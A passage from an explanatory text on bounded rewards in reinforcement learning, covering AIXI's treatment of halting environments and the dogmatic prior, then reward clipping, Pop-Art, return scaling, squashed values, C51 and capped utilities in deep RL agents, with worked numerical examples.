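However, AIXI may continue to believe that some actions could kill it. Given a choice between a safe action and jumping off a cliff, an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 never jumps. The hypotheses "jumping is fatal" and "jumping is harmless" then predict the same observations, so their relative weights don't change and the agent remains cautious.

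### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that stops producing output may be a hypothesis that has nothing more to predict.

They illustrate the issue with a "perilous" environment that has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment stops. The reward at step t has weight 1/2^t, so the weights sum to 1.

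An agent that always takes action 1 gets a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its reward at step t only if the environment has not stopped by then, which has probability 1/2^t. Its value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

Both actions have the same expected immediate reward, since a 50% chance of 2 has an expected value of 1. Action 2 is worse only because it puts all later rewards at risk.

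Wyeth and Hutter's alternative treats the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The agent considers every probability distribution that could result from assigning the missing probability to possible continuations, and values a policy by its lowest expected utility across these distributions.

If rewards cannot be negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so this method gives the same values as the death interpretation. But in the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. Let W be the value of always taking action 2. Half the time, the agent gets a reward of 2 with weight 1/2, followed by a future worth W/2. The rest of the time, it assumes the worst continuation. So W = 1/2 × (1 + W/2) + 1/2 × 1, which gives W = 4/3, and the agent now prefers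 action 2.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention Ray Solomonoff's proposal to ignore programs that stop predicting and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the perilous environment, this makes action 2 look perfectly safe.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with reward 0 afterwards | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst possible reward afterwards | 1 | 4/3 |
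| Rescaling, so that the environment never stops | 1 | 2 |

Treating the missing probability as ignorance also means that an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 has no reason to seek the end of its percepts. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the worst continuation worse by the same amount per step, so all policies lose the same value and their ranking does not change. If the end of percepts really is death, though, the agent is basing its choices on rewards it will never receive.

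Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They leave open whether some way of rescaling the probabilities has a better philosophical basis.

### Heaven and hell

Whichever interpretation is right, a single mistake can lose the entire range of utility even when rewards are bounded. Hutter gives an example with two "heaven-and-hell" environments. In one, choosing action A at the first step leads to a reward of 1 forever (heaven), while action B leads to a reward of 0 forever (hell). In the other, the actions are swapped. At γ = 0.99, the wrong choice loses 100 points, the full range.

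No policy does well in both environments, because the agent must choose before it has any evidence. Tossing a coin gives an expected return of 50 in each. AIXI picks the action that leads to heaven in the environment with the greater weight, even if the weights differ only slightly.

Hutter suggests judging an agent by how many wrong decisions it makes, so that this mistake counts as one error instead of a lifetime of lost reward. That seems like a fair way to judge the agent's reasoning, but the agent still receives no reward.

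Such environments also undermine a result Hutter proved in AIXI's favour. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that treats the two identically until they first differ, then sends the policy to heaven and the rival to hell.

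### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use hell to make AIXI follow almost any policy they like. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. Leike's thesis gives a slightly revised version of their construction, which works as follows:

1. Choose any computable policy, called the dogma here, and a small number ε.
2. For every environment, add a counterpart that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the dogma. If the agent ever deviates, the counterpart gives a reward of 0 from then on.
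3. Give the counterparts a fraction 1 − ε of the total weight and the original environments the remaining ε.

All the original environments keep some weight, so this is still a legitimate prior for AIXI. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior. As long as the agent obeys, each environment and its counterpart predict the same percepts, so experience never shifts weight from one group to the other. If value is measured as a fraction of the highest possible return, deviating is worth at most ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε. The agent therefore obeys if it expects obedience to be worth more than ε.

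For example, suppose ε is 0.001 and the dogma is to press the left of two buttons forever. The left button gives a reward of 0.1 per step and the right one would give 1. The agent values pressing left at 0.1 and pressing right at no more than 0.001, so it always presses left. A single press of the right button would give a reward of 1, which is impossible under all the counterparts, so the agent would rule out hell permanently. But it assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to losing all future reward if it presses that button.

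The dogma can be worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If following the dogma gets a third of the bits right, AIXI with this prior also gets a third right, while random guessing would get half. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some prior makes AIXI's value at the start of its life almost equal to that policy's value in every environment. Some versions of AIXI therefore score close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

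### Why bounding rewards does not remove the threat

A bound on utility protects an agent from Pascal-style offers, which promise an enormous reward with a tiny probability. If value lies between 0 and 1, an offer that is genuine with probability 10^−20 can add at most 10^−20 to the value of accepting it, however large the promised reward.

The dogmatic prior needs no large numbers. Hell is just the lowest ordinary reward repeated forever, and the threat is effective because the agent thinks it is likely. Let V be the value of obeying, A the value of deviating if there is no hell, and q the probability of hell after deviating. The agent obeys if V is greater than (1 − q) × A, or

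q > 1 − V/A

In the two-button example, q must exceed 90%. If obeying is worth 0.5 and deviating would be worth 0.9, q must exceed 44%. A hell with a probability of one in a billion deters the agent only if deviating would otherwise raise its value by less than about one part in a billion. Multiplying every reward by a million doesn't change these thresholds, because V and A grow by the same factor.

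An agent that is doing well is easier to threaten. If V is already 0.999, a 0.2% chance of hell deters it from any deviation, because A cannot exceed 1. The same caution made a bounded agent refuse the devil's later deals.

If utility had no lower bound, much smaller weights would be enough for a threat to work, because a short program could specify a loss of 9^(9^9) points. Bounding utility therefore makes threats harder to construct, but it cannot help an agent whose prior already makes hell likely.

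### Conditions and replies

The proof requires a computable dogma, bounded rewards, and finitely many actions and percepts. The agent must also expect more than ε from obeying the dogma. If it expects less, it has little to lose by disobeying and may do so.

A very short horizon can also stop AIXI from following the dogma. Hutter had shown that AIXI succeeds in the sequence task if it maximizes only the next reward. Such an agent learns to predict when the next guess the dogma prescribes will be wrong. Obeying is then worth almost nothing, so the threat doesn't deter the agent from deviating. An agent with a longer horizon still expects deviating to forfeit the rewards for later correct guesses under the dogma.

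One reply is that the dogmatic prior is unnatural. AIXI's weights depend on the lengths of programs, so this prior requires an odd programming language in which the counterparts are short. Leike and Hutter agree that such languages should count as unnatural, but they found no satisfactory way to define a natural one. An obvious test is whether a language can run programs written in a standard language with little extra code. Their language passes, since it needs only 10 extra bits when ε is 0.001 and 30 when ε is one in a billion. Translating the other way takes roughly the number of bits needed to describe the differences between the two languages, including the dogma, so a simple dogma such as "do nothing" adds few bits. Requiring short translations also means choosing a standard language, which raises the same problem of defining a natural one.

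For pure prediction, changing the language adds only a limited number of errors, because the data eventually outweigh the prior. AIXI's data depend on its actions, so a bad prior can stop it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct that prior. Leike concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of prior. AIXI still learns the true value of the policy it follows, but not the value of the alternatives.

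Another response is to consider only environments with finitely many states and no permanent mistakes. In these environments, an agent with a growing horizon learns to act optimally under any prior that gives each hypothesis some weight. Because hell is not among the agent's hypotheses, the threat of hell cannot influence it. But the agent also could not recognise a real trap.

A third option is to add exploration. With ε = 0.001, an agent that uses Thompson sampling would draw one of the original environments about once in 1,000 draws. If the best policy there differed from the dogma, the agent would try it and could discover that the threat was false, but if the threat was real, it would be in hell permanently. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with stating the dilemma that an agent in an environment with traps either gets caught in one or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

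Leike shows that Thompson sampling's average loss of reward per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero under two conditions. The agent must lose a shrinking share of its remaining value to repairing mistakes as it ages, and the discount weights must satisfy some restrictions. Geometric discounting makes the first condition hard to meet. At γ = 0.99, an agent that spends 100 steps without reward on a repair can lose 63% of its remaining value, whether it is 10 steps old or a million. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly with the square root of the agent's age, so the agent loses a shrinking share of its remaining value to the same repair.

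## Clipping and normalising rewards in deep reinforcement learning

Theorists bound AIXI's rewards so that every policy has a well-defined value. Programmers who train neural networks limit rewards because a network learns badly when the numbers it must predict are very large or vary widely in size. Reward clipping replaces every reward outside a fixed interval with the nearest end of that interval, so it can change which policy is best. Reward normalisation shifts or rescales rewards using statistics gathered during training. Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but in practice the divisor changes as the agent learns.

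### Why reward size matters to a network

A value network compares its prediction of the return with a target and changes its weights in proportion to the error. In DQN, the target is the latest reward plus γ times the network's estimate of the next state's value. If rewards are 1,000 times larger, the targets and errors are too, and so is each update to the network's last layer.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that the size of the targets affects updates to earlier layers even more strongly. These updates depend on the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both grow with the targets. The updates therefore grow with the square of the targets' size, so a thousandfold increase in the targets makes them a million times larger.

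In a single game, a programmer can compensate for large rewards by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. This doesn't work when one program has to learn many games with the same settings. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* that the highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. A learning rate low enough for Video Pinball would hardly change the network in Surround.

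### Clipping in DQN

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained DQN on seven games with the same settings. During training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, but they tested the agents on the real scores. This limited the size of the errors, so one learning rate worked for all seven games. They warned that it could also hurt performance, because the agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. Later programs clip rewards to the interval from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers.

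Clipping can hide differences in the size of rewards from the agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost can earn 1,600, as much as 64 pellets. After clipping, each earns 1. At γ = 0.99, two pellets on successive steps have a return of 1.99 and a ghost has a return of 1, so the agent prefers two pellets worth 50 points to a ghost worth 1,600.

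The clipped agent is extremely risk-averse about gains. Even the smallest reward the game can give reaches the ceiling of 1, so the agent prefers one point for sure to a 99.9% chance of a million points in a single step, which is worth only 0.999. It is equally risk-seeking about losses, and prefers a 99.9% chance of losing a million points to losing one point for sure.

Clipping does not make the agent risk-averse about the number of rewards. Without discounting, it would give up a certain point for a one-in-a-million chance of scoring two million times. With γ = 0.99, it would refuse that gamble, but only because most of the rewards would come late.

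The cap applies to each step separately, so the total reward also depends on how the game divides its points among steps. Ten points count as 1 if they arrive on a single step, but as 10 if they arrive one per step. If Ms. Pac-Man eats a pellet and a ghost on the same step, the ghost adds nothing. This is a smaller version of the earlier problem, in which people in a distant galaxy made the agent's own contribution worthless.

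Clipping can also lead an agent to ignore a large loss. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the game Asterix, whose six-digit score counter returns to zero when it reaches a million. The agent receives this reset as a reward of −1,000,000, so the best policy is to stop scoring just before it happens. Clipping reduces the penalty to −1, which the agent can make up with its next success, so it has little reason to stop.

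### Bowling and Skiing

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, give the example of a bowling game with a single throw. If the reward is the number of pins that fall, clipping gives a strike the same reward as a single pin, so every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal.

Rainbow and Ape-X DQN, two strong agents trained on clipped rewards, scored 30.0 and 17.6 in the real Atari game. Random play scored 35.2 and an average human 161. Pohlen and colleagues' agent learned from unclipped rewards and scored 216.3, but it also had human demonstrations and a γ of 0.999, so clipping may not explain the whole gap.

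*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) explains that the player in Skiing receives a small negative reward at each step for the time spent, plus a penalty of five seconds for each missed gate, imposed only at the finish. Clipping turns the total gate penalty into −1, whether the player missed one gate or all of them. The best policy is then to reach the bottom as fast as possible, regardless of the gates.

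Removing clipping creates a different problem if γ is too low. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of c at each step and P when it finishes. If it waits one more step before finishing, its total discounted penalty is c + γP instead of P. Waiting is therefore better whenever P is greater than c/(1 − γ), which is 100c at γ = 0.99. At 15 actions a second, 100 steps take less than seven seconds, so an agent that has missed two gates will put off finishing for as long as it can. With clipping, c and P both equal 1, so the agent does better by finishing sooner.

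*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* describes this incentive to delay and uses a γ of about 0.9998 to avoid it. Its agent scored −3,697 on Skiing, better than the human score of −4,337. Ordinary DQN with otherwise identical settings scored −29,751, so a long horizon alone was not enough. *Agent57* (2020) treats Skiing as a standard example of how hard it is to connect an early action with a late result.

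Schaul and colleagues found that a network's initial predictions can also slow learning. An untrained network predicts values near zero, but the true values in Skiing are strongly negative, and their agent took about 500 million frames to learn the average value. When they started the network's predictions at the average return instead, the agent reached human level in under 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57.

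### Rescaling instead of clipping

Dividing all rewards by 100 does not change the agent's preferences, so a ghost is still worth 64 pellets. Subtracting a constant from each reward can change its preferences when the agent can affect how long the task lasts.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that scaling or shifting rewards does not affect a standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, if the method first normalises the returns to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proof assumes that a shift adds the same amount to every return, which is not true if the agent can end an episode early.

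The designer usually doesn't know the right scale in advance, so the program has to estimate it from experience, and the estimate changes as the agent improves. Suppose the program divides each reward by a running standard deviation, which rises from 10 to 50 during training. A reward of 100 counts as 10 early in training and as 2 later. If the agent learns from stored experience from both periods, it treats the early reward as five times the size of an identical later one.

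### How Pop-Art works

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed Pop-Art to adjust the scale without disturbing what the network has already learned. The network's last layer produces a normalised output n from its weights w and a constant b, and the predicted value is σn + μ. Here μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the targets. For each new target Y, the program does the following:

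1. It moves the mean a small fraction β of the way towards Y, so the new mean is μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βY.
2. It updates the running average of the squared targets in the same way, then subtracts the square of μ′ and takes the square root. This gives the new scale, σ′.
3. It corrects the last layer so that every prediction stays the same. It multiplies w by σ/σ′ and replaces b with (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.
4. It trains the network to bring its normalised output closer to (Y − μ′)/σ′.

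Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network's normalised output for some state is 0.4, so it predicts a value of 12. A target of 110 arrives from a different state. With β = 0.1, the mean rises to 20 and the scale to about 30.4. Without step 3, the first state's prediction would jump to 32.1, although the agent has learned nothing new about that state. Step 3 changes the state's normalised output to −0.26, which keeps the prediction at 12. The normalised target for the other state is 2.96.

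Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalised target is at most √((1 − β)/β) from zero, however large the raw target is. This limit is 3 in the example and about 100 at β = 0.0001. The bound applies only to the numbers used for training. The program converts predictions back to the original scale, so the agent can still prefer 1,600 points to 50, and its utility function is no more bounded than before.

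In a small test, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 to decimal. Every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalisation, the network needed a very small learning rate to remain stable when it met these large targets, and it learned little between them. Normalisation without step 3 allowed faster learning, but each large target disrupted the predictions for small numbers. Pop-Art avoided both problems.

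### What changed in the games

For their main experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues used Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games with γ = 0.99. They measured the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each update, and took its median size in each game. For the middle 95% of games, these medians covered:

- more than six orders of magnitude with neither clipping nor Pop-Art
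- almost four with clipping
- less than two with Pop-Art and no clipping, from about 1 to 20

Without clipping or normalisation, any single learning rate was far too high for some games or far too low for others. Clipping still left a wide spread across games because returns also depend on how often rewards arrive.

Pop-Art matched or beat the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, its median advantage was only 0.4 percentage points and its mean advantage was 34, but the two agents' scores differed greatly in individual games.

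| Game | Random | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −9,022 | −13,585 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

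In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent pursued ghosts. Performance in Skiing was worse without clipping, which is consistent with the agent having learned to delay its penalties.

In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at everything else that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor, since both agents considered only about the next dozen seconds. An agent that receives unclipped rewards but has a short horizon may pursue a large immediate reward at the expense of its later score.

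The difference was much greater when a single network learned all 57 games at once. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a system called IMPALA this way, with separate values of μ and σ for each game. The table shows its median score as a percentage of human performance.

| | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
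| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without normalisation, games with large returns dominated the updates, and the network learned nothing in at least half of the games. The running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling. Pop-Art also helped when rewards were clipped, because games still differed in how often they gave rewards. A separate value output for each game did not help without normalisation, so the extra outputs cannot explain the gain.

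### Why clipping often raised scores

Schaul and colleagues compared clipping with several ways of rescaling rewards in agents that learned a single value function. Clipping had the highest mean score across the 57 games, even though it made Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve. They suggest that many Atari games are designed so that a player who collects as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, also gets a high score. In some games, including Ms. Pac-Man, an agent trained on clipped rewards could score higher than one trained on the points themselves. Van Hasselt and colleagues found the opposite for Ms. Pac-Man, so the effect of clipping also depends on the rest of the agent.

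Clipping also gives small rewards more influence on training. If a game gives 10 points for common events and 10,000 for a rare one, training on raw scores mostly adjusts the network to predict the rare event. After clipping, the common events supply most of the training signal, and the agent can improve steadily by learning to cause them.

Sullivan and colleagues tested PPO on the same games with and without reward clipping. They added five techniques from DreamerV3 for handling large or varied rewards, the most effective of which was squashing the values that the network predicts. The techniques recovered most of the performance that PPO lost without clipping, but PPO still scored slightly lower than it did with clipping alone. They made little difference when rewards were clipped.

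These results are weak evidence about tasks outside Atari. In an investment task with many small gains and an occasional total loss, an agent that treats every gain and loss as the same size could look successful until it went bankrupt.

### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues' own method divides the network's errors, instead of its rewards or targets, by a number σ. They wanted σ to match the typical size of an error early in training, when the network knows little. The error is R + γV′ − V, where R is the reward, V the predicted value of the current state and V′ that of the next. They rewrite it as

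R + γ(V′ − V) − (1 − γ)V

and treat the three terms as independent, so that their variances add up. They then use observed returns in place of predicted values and drop the small terms, which leaves

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E(G²)

where E(G²) is the average squared return. The discount factor has a variance because it counts as 0 on the last step of an episode, when nothing follows. For long episodes and γ close to 1, this variance is roughly 1 divided by the average episode length.

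To see why the second term is needed, suppose an agent earns exactly 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode. The rewards have a standard deviation of zero, so we can't divide by it. But the network still has to learn returns of up to 100 and a sudden drop at the end. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a σ of about 2.9. If every reward were 50 instead, σ would be 50 times larger and the scaled errors would stay the same.

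The method estimates σ from all the data the agent has seen, so one unusual event does not change it much. It also checks the current batch before each update, in case a reward is far larger than any before it.

In agents with a single value function, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to scores. Schaul and colleagues think this is mainly because Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, already rescales the updates to each weight. But scaling greatly improved an agent that learned ten value functions at once, one for each pairing of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards. Without scaling, the unclipped values with long horizons dominated the training of the shared network.

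Pop-Art did almost as well in this test on most measures, but not on the median score. Its statistics follow recent data. In Asterix, resets of the score counter made these statistics jump, and performance then collapsed repeatedly.

### Rewards that grow within a task

A single scale may also be unsuitable when rewards grow during a task. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, built a game that starts as Pong, with rewards of 1 and −1. After the player scores 10 points, it turns into Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. Pop-Art made little progress beyond Pong, probably because the first rewards from Atlantis raised σ so much that the errors from Pong became tiny, and the agent stopped learning the skills it needed to reach Atlantis.

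The second game was a version of Pong with each reward multiplied by 2^n, where n was the player's score, and Pop-Art failed almost completely at it. Rescaling preserves the agent's goal in such tasks, but it can't ensure that the network learns the small early steps that the large rewards depend on.

### What current agents do

Clipping is still routine in Atari research, and Castro described it in 2025 as part of the benchmark's usual set-up. He points out that it hides information, because rewards of 1 and 1,000 look the same to the agent even if they come from very different situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists both clipping and normalisation among PPO's implementation details.

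DreamerV3 divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, averaged over recent batches. A few extreme returns have little effect on this range. Sullivan and colleagues explain that dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise when rewards are rare and most returns are close to zero. DreamerV3 avoids this by rescaling only when the range is greater than 1.

Many policy-gradient programs normalise the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method of subtracting the batch's mean advantage and dividing by its standard deviation. It notes that this changes the direction of the update as well as its size, and that these estimates are noisy in small batches. Language-model training often applies the same idea to a group of answers to one prompt.

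*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that one answer's reward can then affect how the program treats the others. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their normalised values are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, so training encourages the third answer. If the last reward were 100 instead of 3, the third answer's normalised value would fall to −0.48 and training would discourage it.

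Normalising rewards within small groups can also make a learner risk-averse, which dividing by a constant never does. Suppose answer A always gets a reward of 1, while answer B gets a million with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. B's expected reward is 10,000. In a group with two copies of each, both copies of B usually get nothing, and normalisation gives them −0.87 and the copies of A +0.87. When one copy of B gets the million, its normalised value is only 1.5, the maximum possible in a group of four. B's normalised value averages about −0.84, so training favours A. In a batch large enough to contain many of the million-point rewards, the mean and standard deviation would be nearly constant and training would favour B.

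Recent experiments suggest that whether to normalise rewards depends on the task. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to seek states from which they can influence what happens next. Normalising rewards made no significant difference in tasks with continuous movements, but in Craftax-Classic, a survival game, normalising throughout training significantly reduced the influence the agents learned to achieve.

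*Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) clips only the part of the reward that penalises high speed. It trains controllers to balance a two-link pendulum and to hold a robot arm steady. Rare moments of very high speed produced huge penalties, which dominated the training of the value network. Capping the penalty reduced the network's errors and restored much of the performance in cases where the full penalty had made learning fail. The reward for correct position was unchanged, so clipping removed only the differences in reward between very high speeds.

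## Squashed values and limits on the whole return

Clipping limits each reward before the agent adds them up. A designer can also leave the rewards unchanged and apply a curve to the return, so that each extra point counts for less as the return grows. Many Atari agents apply such a curve at every update of their value estimates, mainly to make learning easier. An agent can instead apply a utility function once, to the total of all its rewards. These last two methods lead to different choices when outcomes depend on chance.

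### The transformed Bellman update

Pohlen and colleagues' agent, which learned from unclipped Atari rewards, stored its values in squashed form. The squashing function is

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

where sign(z) is 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z, and ε is 0.01. It turns a value of 100 into about 10 and a value of 10,000 into 199. At each update, the program unsquashes its estimate for the next state, multiplies it by γ, adds the reward and squashes the result:

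q(s, a) = expected value of h(reward + γ × h⁻¹(largest q in the next state))

In a deterministic world, each action has only one possible result, so the equation for q involves no averaging over outcomes. Applying h⁻¹ to both sides then gives the ordinary Bellman equation for h⁻¹(q), so h⁻¹(q) is the true value. Since h always increases, the action with the highest true value also has the highest q, and the agent's preferences stay the same even though the network predicts smaller numbers.

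Squashing values worked well in practice. In a test on six games by Pohlen and colleagues, performance was significantly worse with either the ordinary update or Pop-Art. According to Dann and Thangarajah, squashing had become the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards by 2021, and Agent57 used it. In their game that switches from Pong to Atlantis, an agent with squashed values made some progress in the second part, which Pop-Art hardly reached. The agent with squashed values failed almost completely when rewards doubled with every point. A logarithm would compress such rewards more strongly, but its inverse is an exponential, whose slope is unbounded, and the proof that the updates converge requires a bounded slope.

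### Averaging squashed values

When an action has several possible results, the update averages their squashed values, so the squashing and unsquashing no longer cancel. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 100 points and a gamble with an even chance of 220 points or nothing. The gamble has the higher mean, 110. But ignoring the small term εz, the sure 100 has a squashed value of √101 − 1 = 9.05 and the gamble averages (√221 − 1)/2 = 6.93, so the agent takes the sure 100.

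For losses, the curve bends the other way, so the agent would rather take a 50% chance of losing 220 points than lose 100 for sure.

Squashing makes the agent cautious about gains but does not bound its utility. Like the square root that Cramer proposed for the St Petersburg gamble, the function h is concave for positive values and has no upper limit. For very large values, the term εz dominates and h is almost a straight line. The agent therefore prefers a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than a billion points to a sure 100. Without squashing, it would need slightly more than 100 million, so squashing raises the required prize about tenfold but does not stop the agent from taking long shots.

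van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, study a wider family of curved updates. In one of them, the agent replaces γ times the next state's value v with (v + 1)^γ − 1. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 1, and another leads to a state worth 200 with probability 1% and otherwise ends the task. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.5, the actions are worth 0.5 and 1, so the long shot wins. With the curved update, they are worth 0.41 and 0.13, and the safe action wins.

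The paper treats this as a change in what the agent values, like changing γ, because the equation defines those values. That is reasonable if a designer wants a cautious agent. Pohlen and colleagues wanted high scores, so any risk aversion was a side effect.

Chance also weakens the guarantee that learning converges. Pohlen and colleagues prove convergence only for γ below about 0.02, but their agent used 0.999. The proof allows for the worst case, in which a large loss cancels a large future value and the update increases errors. If rewards and initial estimates are never negative, a short calculation shows that each update shrinks errors to at most √γ times their previous size, so exact updates converge for every γ below 1.

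Squashing at every update also makes the order of rewards matter, even without discounting. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 100 points and an even chance of 220 or nothing, and also receives 1,000 points whatever it chooses. If the 1,000 points come before the choice, they don't affect it, because the update counts only future rewards. The agent then takes the sure 100. If they come after the choice, the sure option has a squashed value of √1,101 − 1 = 32.18. The gamble gives a total of 1,220 or 1,000, with an average squashed value of 32.29, so the agent gambles.

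The possible totals and their probabilities are the same in both cases, but the agent chooses differently, so no utility function of the total return can represent its preferences.

### Value networks with a fixed range

Some networks can output values only within a fixed range. The best-known example is C51, which Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced in 2017. It predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns, called atoms. As *Plasticine* (2025) explains, the atoms are evenly spaced between a minimum and a maximum that the designer chooses. If the range is −10 to 10, the atoms are 0.4 apart.

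Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network predicts a return of 8 from the next state. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92, between the atoms at 8.8 and 9.2. The program gives 70% of the probability to the lower atom and 30% to the upper one, which keeps the mean at 8.92. If the next return is 10, the target is 10.9. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* moves any target outside the range to the nearest end, in this case 10.

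C51 applies this limit to each possible return before it takes the mean. Suppose the limit is 10, and the agent can choose either 9 points for sure or an even chance of 30 points and nothing. The network records the 30 as 10, so it values the gamble at 5 and the agent takes the 9. If the program instead applied the limit to the gamble's true mean of 15, it would value the gamble at 10 and the agent would gamble. Limiting returns before averaging therefore makes the agent avoid risk near the top of the range, while limiting the mean only stops it from distinguishing between options whose means are above the top.

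The range is meant as a setting for the estimator, not as part of the goal. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that the range prevents value estimates from growing without limit. A range that covers every return the agent can get does not affect the agent's preferences, but one that is too narrow works like a cap on future return. A range that is much too wide also causes problems, because it spaces the atoms far apart. According to *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), performance should be much better when the atoms are packed closely around the true range of returns.

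Designers often have to reset the range for tasks with different reward sizes. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this impractical and says later methods used quantiles instead. In these methods, the probabilities are fixed and the network learns the corresponding returns, so no preset range is needed.

DreamerV3 keeps a fixed range for returns but makes it very large. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, its value network predicts probabilities for exponentially spaced returns between −(e^20 − 1) and e^20 − 1, or about ±485 million. Even the human record of 89 million points in Video Pinball is well inside this range.

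DreamerV3 spaces the possible returns logarithmically but converts them to ordinary points before taking the mean, so it avoids the risk aversion that a logarithm would cause. For an even chance of 220 points and nothing, an accurate network gives a value of 110. A simpler network could predict ln(return + 1) as a single number and convert the prediction back to points. Trained on squared errors, it would learn the mean of the logarithms, ln(221)/2 = 2.70, which converts to e^2.70 − 1, or about 14 points. An agent using it would prefer a certain 15 points to a gamble with a mean of 110. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* recommends the simpler method for other predictions, but uses the logarithmic spacing for targets that may be random, such as rewards and returns.

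### A cap on the total

Suppose an agent's utility is its total reward, but no total counts for more than 100:

u(G) = the smaller of G and 100

The agent must choose between 30 points for sure and an even chance of 80 points or nothing. If it has no points yet, the sure option is worth 30 and the gamble is worth 40, so it gambles. If it already has 60 points, the sure option brings its total to 90. The gamble either brings its total to 140, which counts as 100, or leaves it at 60, so the gamble's expected utility is 80 and the agent takes the sure 30.

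The two options are the same in both cases, and only the points already earned differ. The agent switches from the gamble to the sure option once it has earned more than 40 points. This is sensible if the designer wants 100 points and has no use for more, since an agent close to its target should play safe.

However, the agent cannot make this choice from the current state of the game alone. It may face the same position with 0 points in one episode and 60 in another, and the best action differs. C51 does not solve the problem, even with a range that ends at 100, because it predicts the return from the current state onwards. A C51 agent that has 60 points but no record of them still values the options at 30 and 40, so it gambles.

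Liu and Koenig discuss the same difficulty for utility functions in general. Bounding the utility of the total reward keeps expected utilities finite wherever they exist, but there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. They also warn that discounting makes optimal policies very hard to find when utility is not linear.

### Tracking past reward with a stock variable

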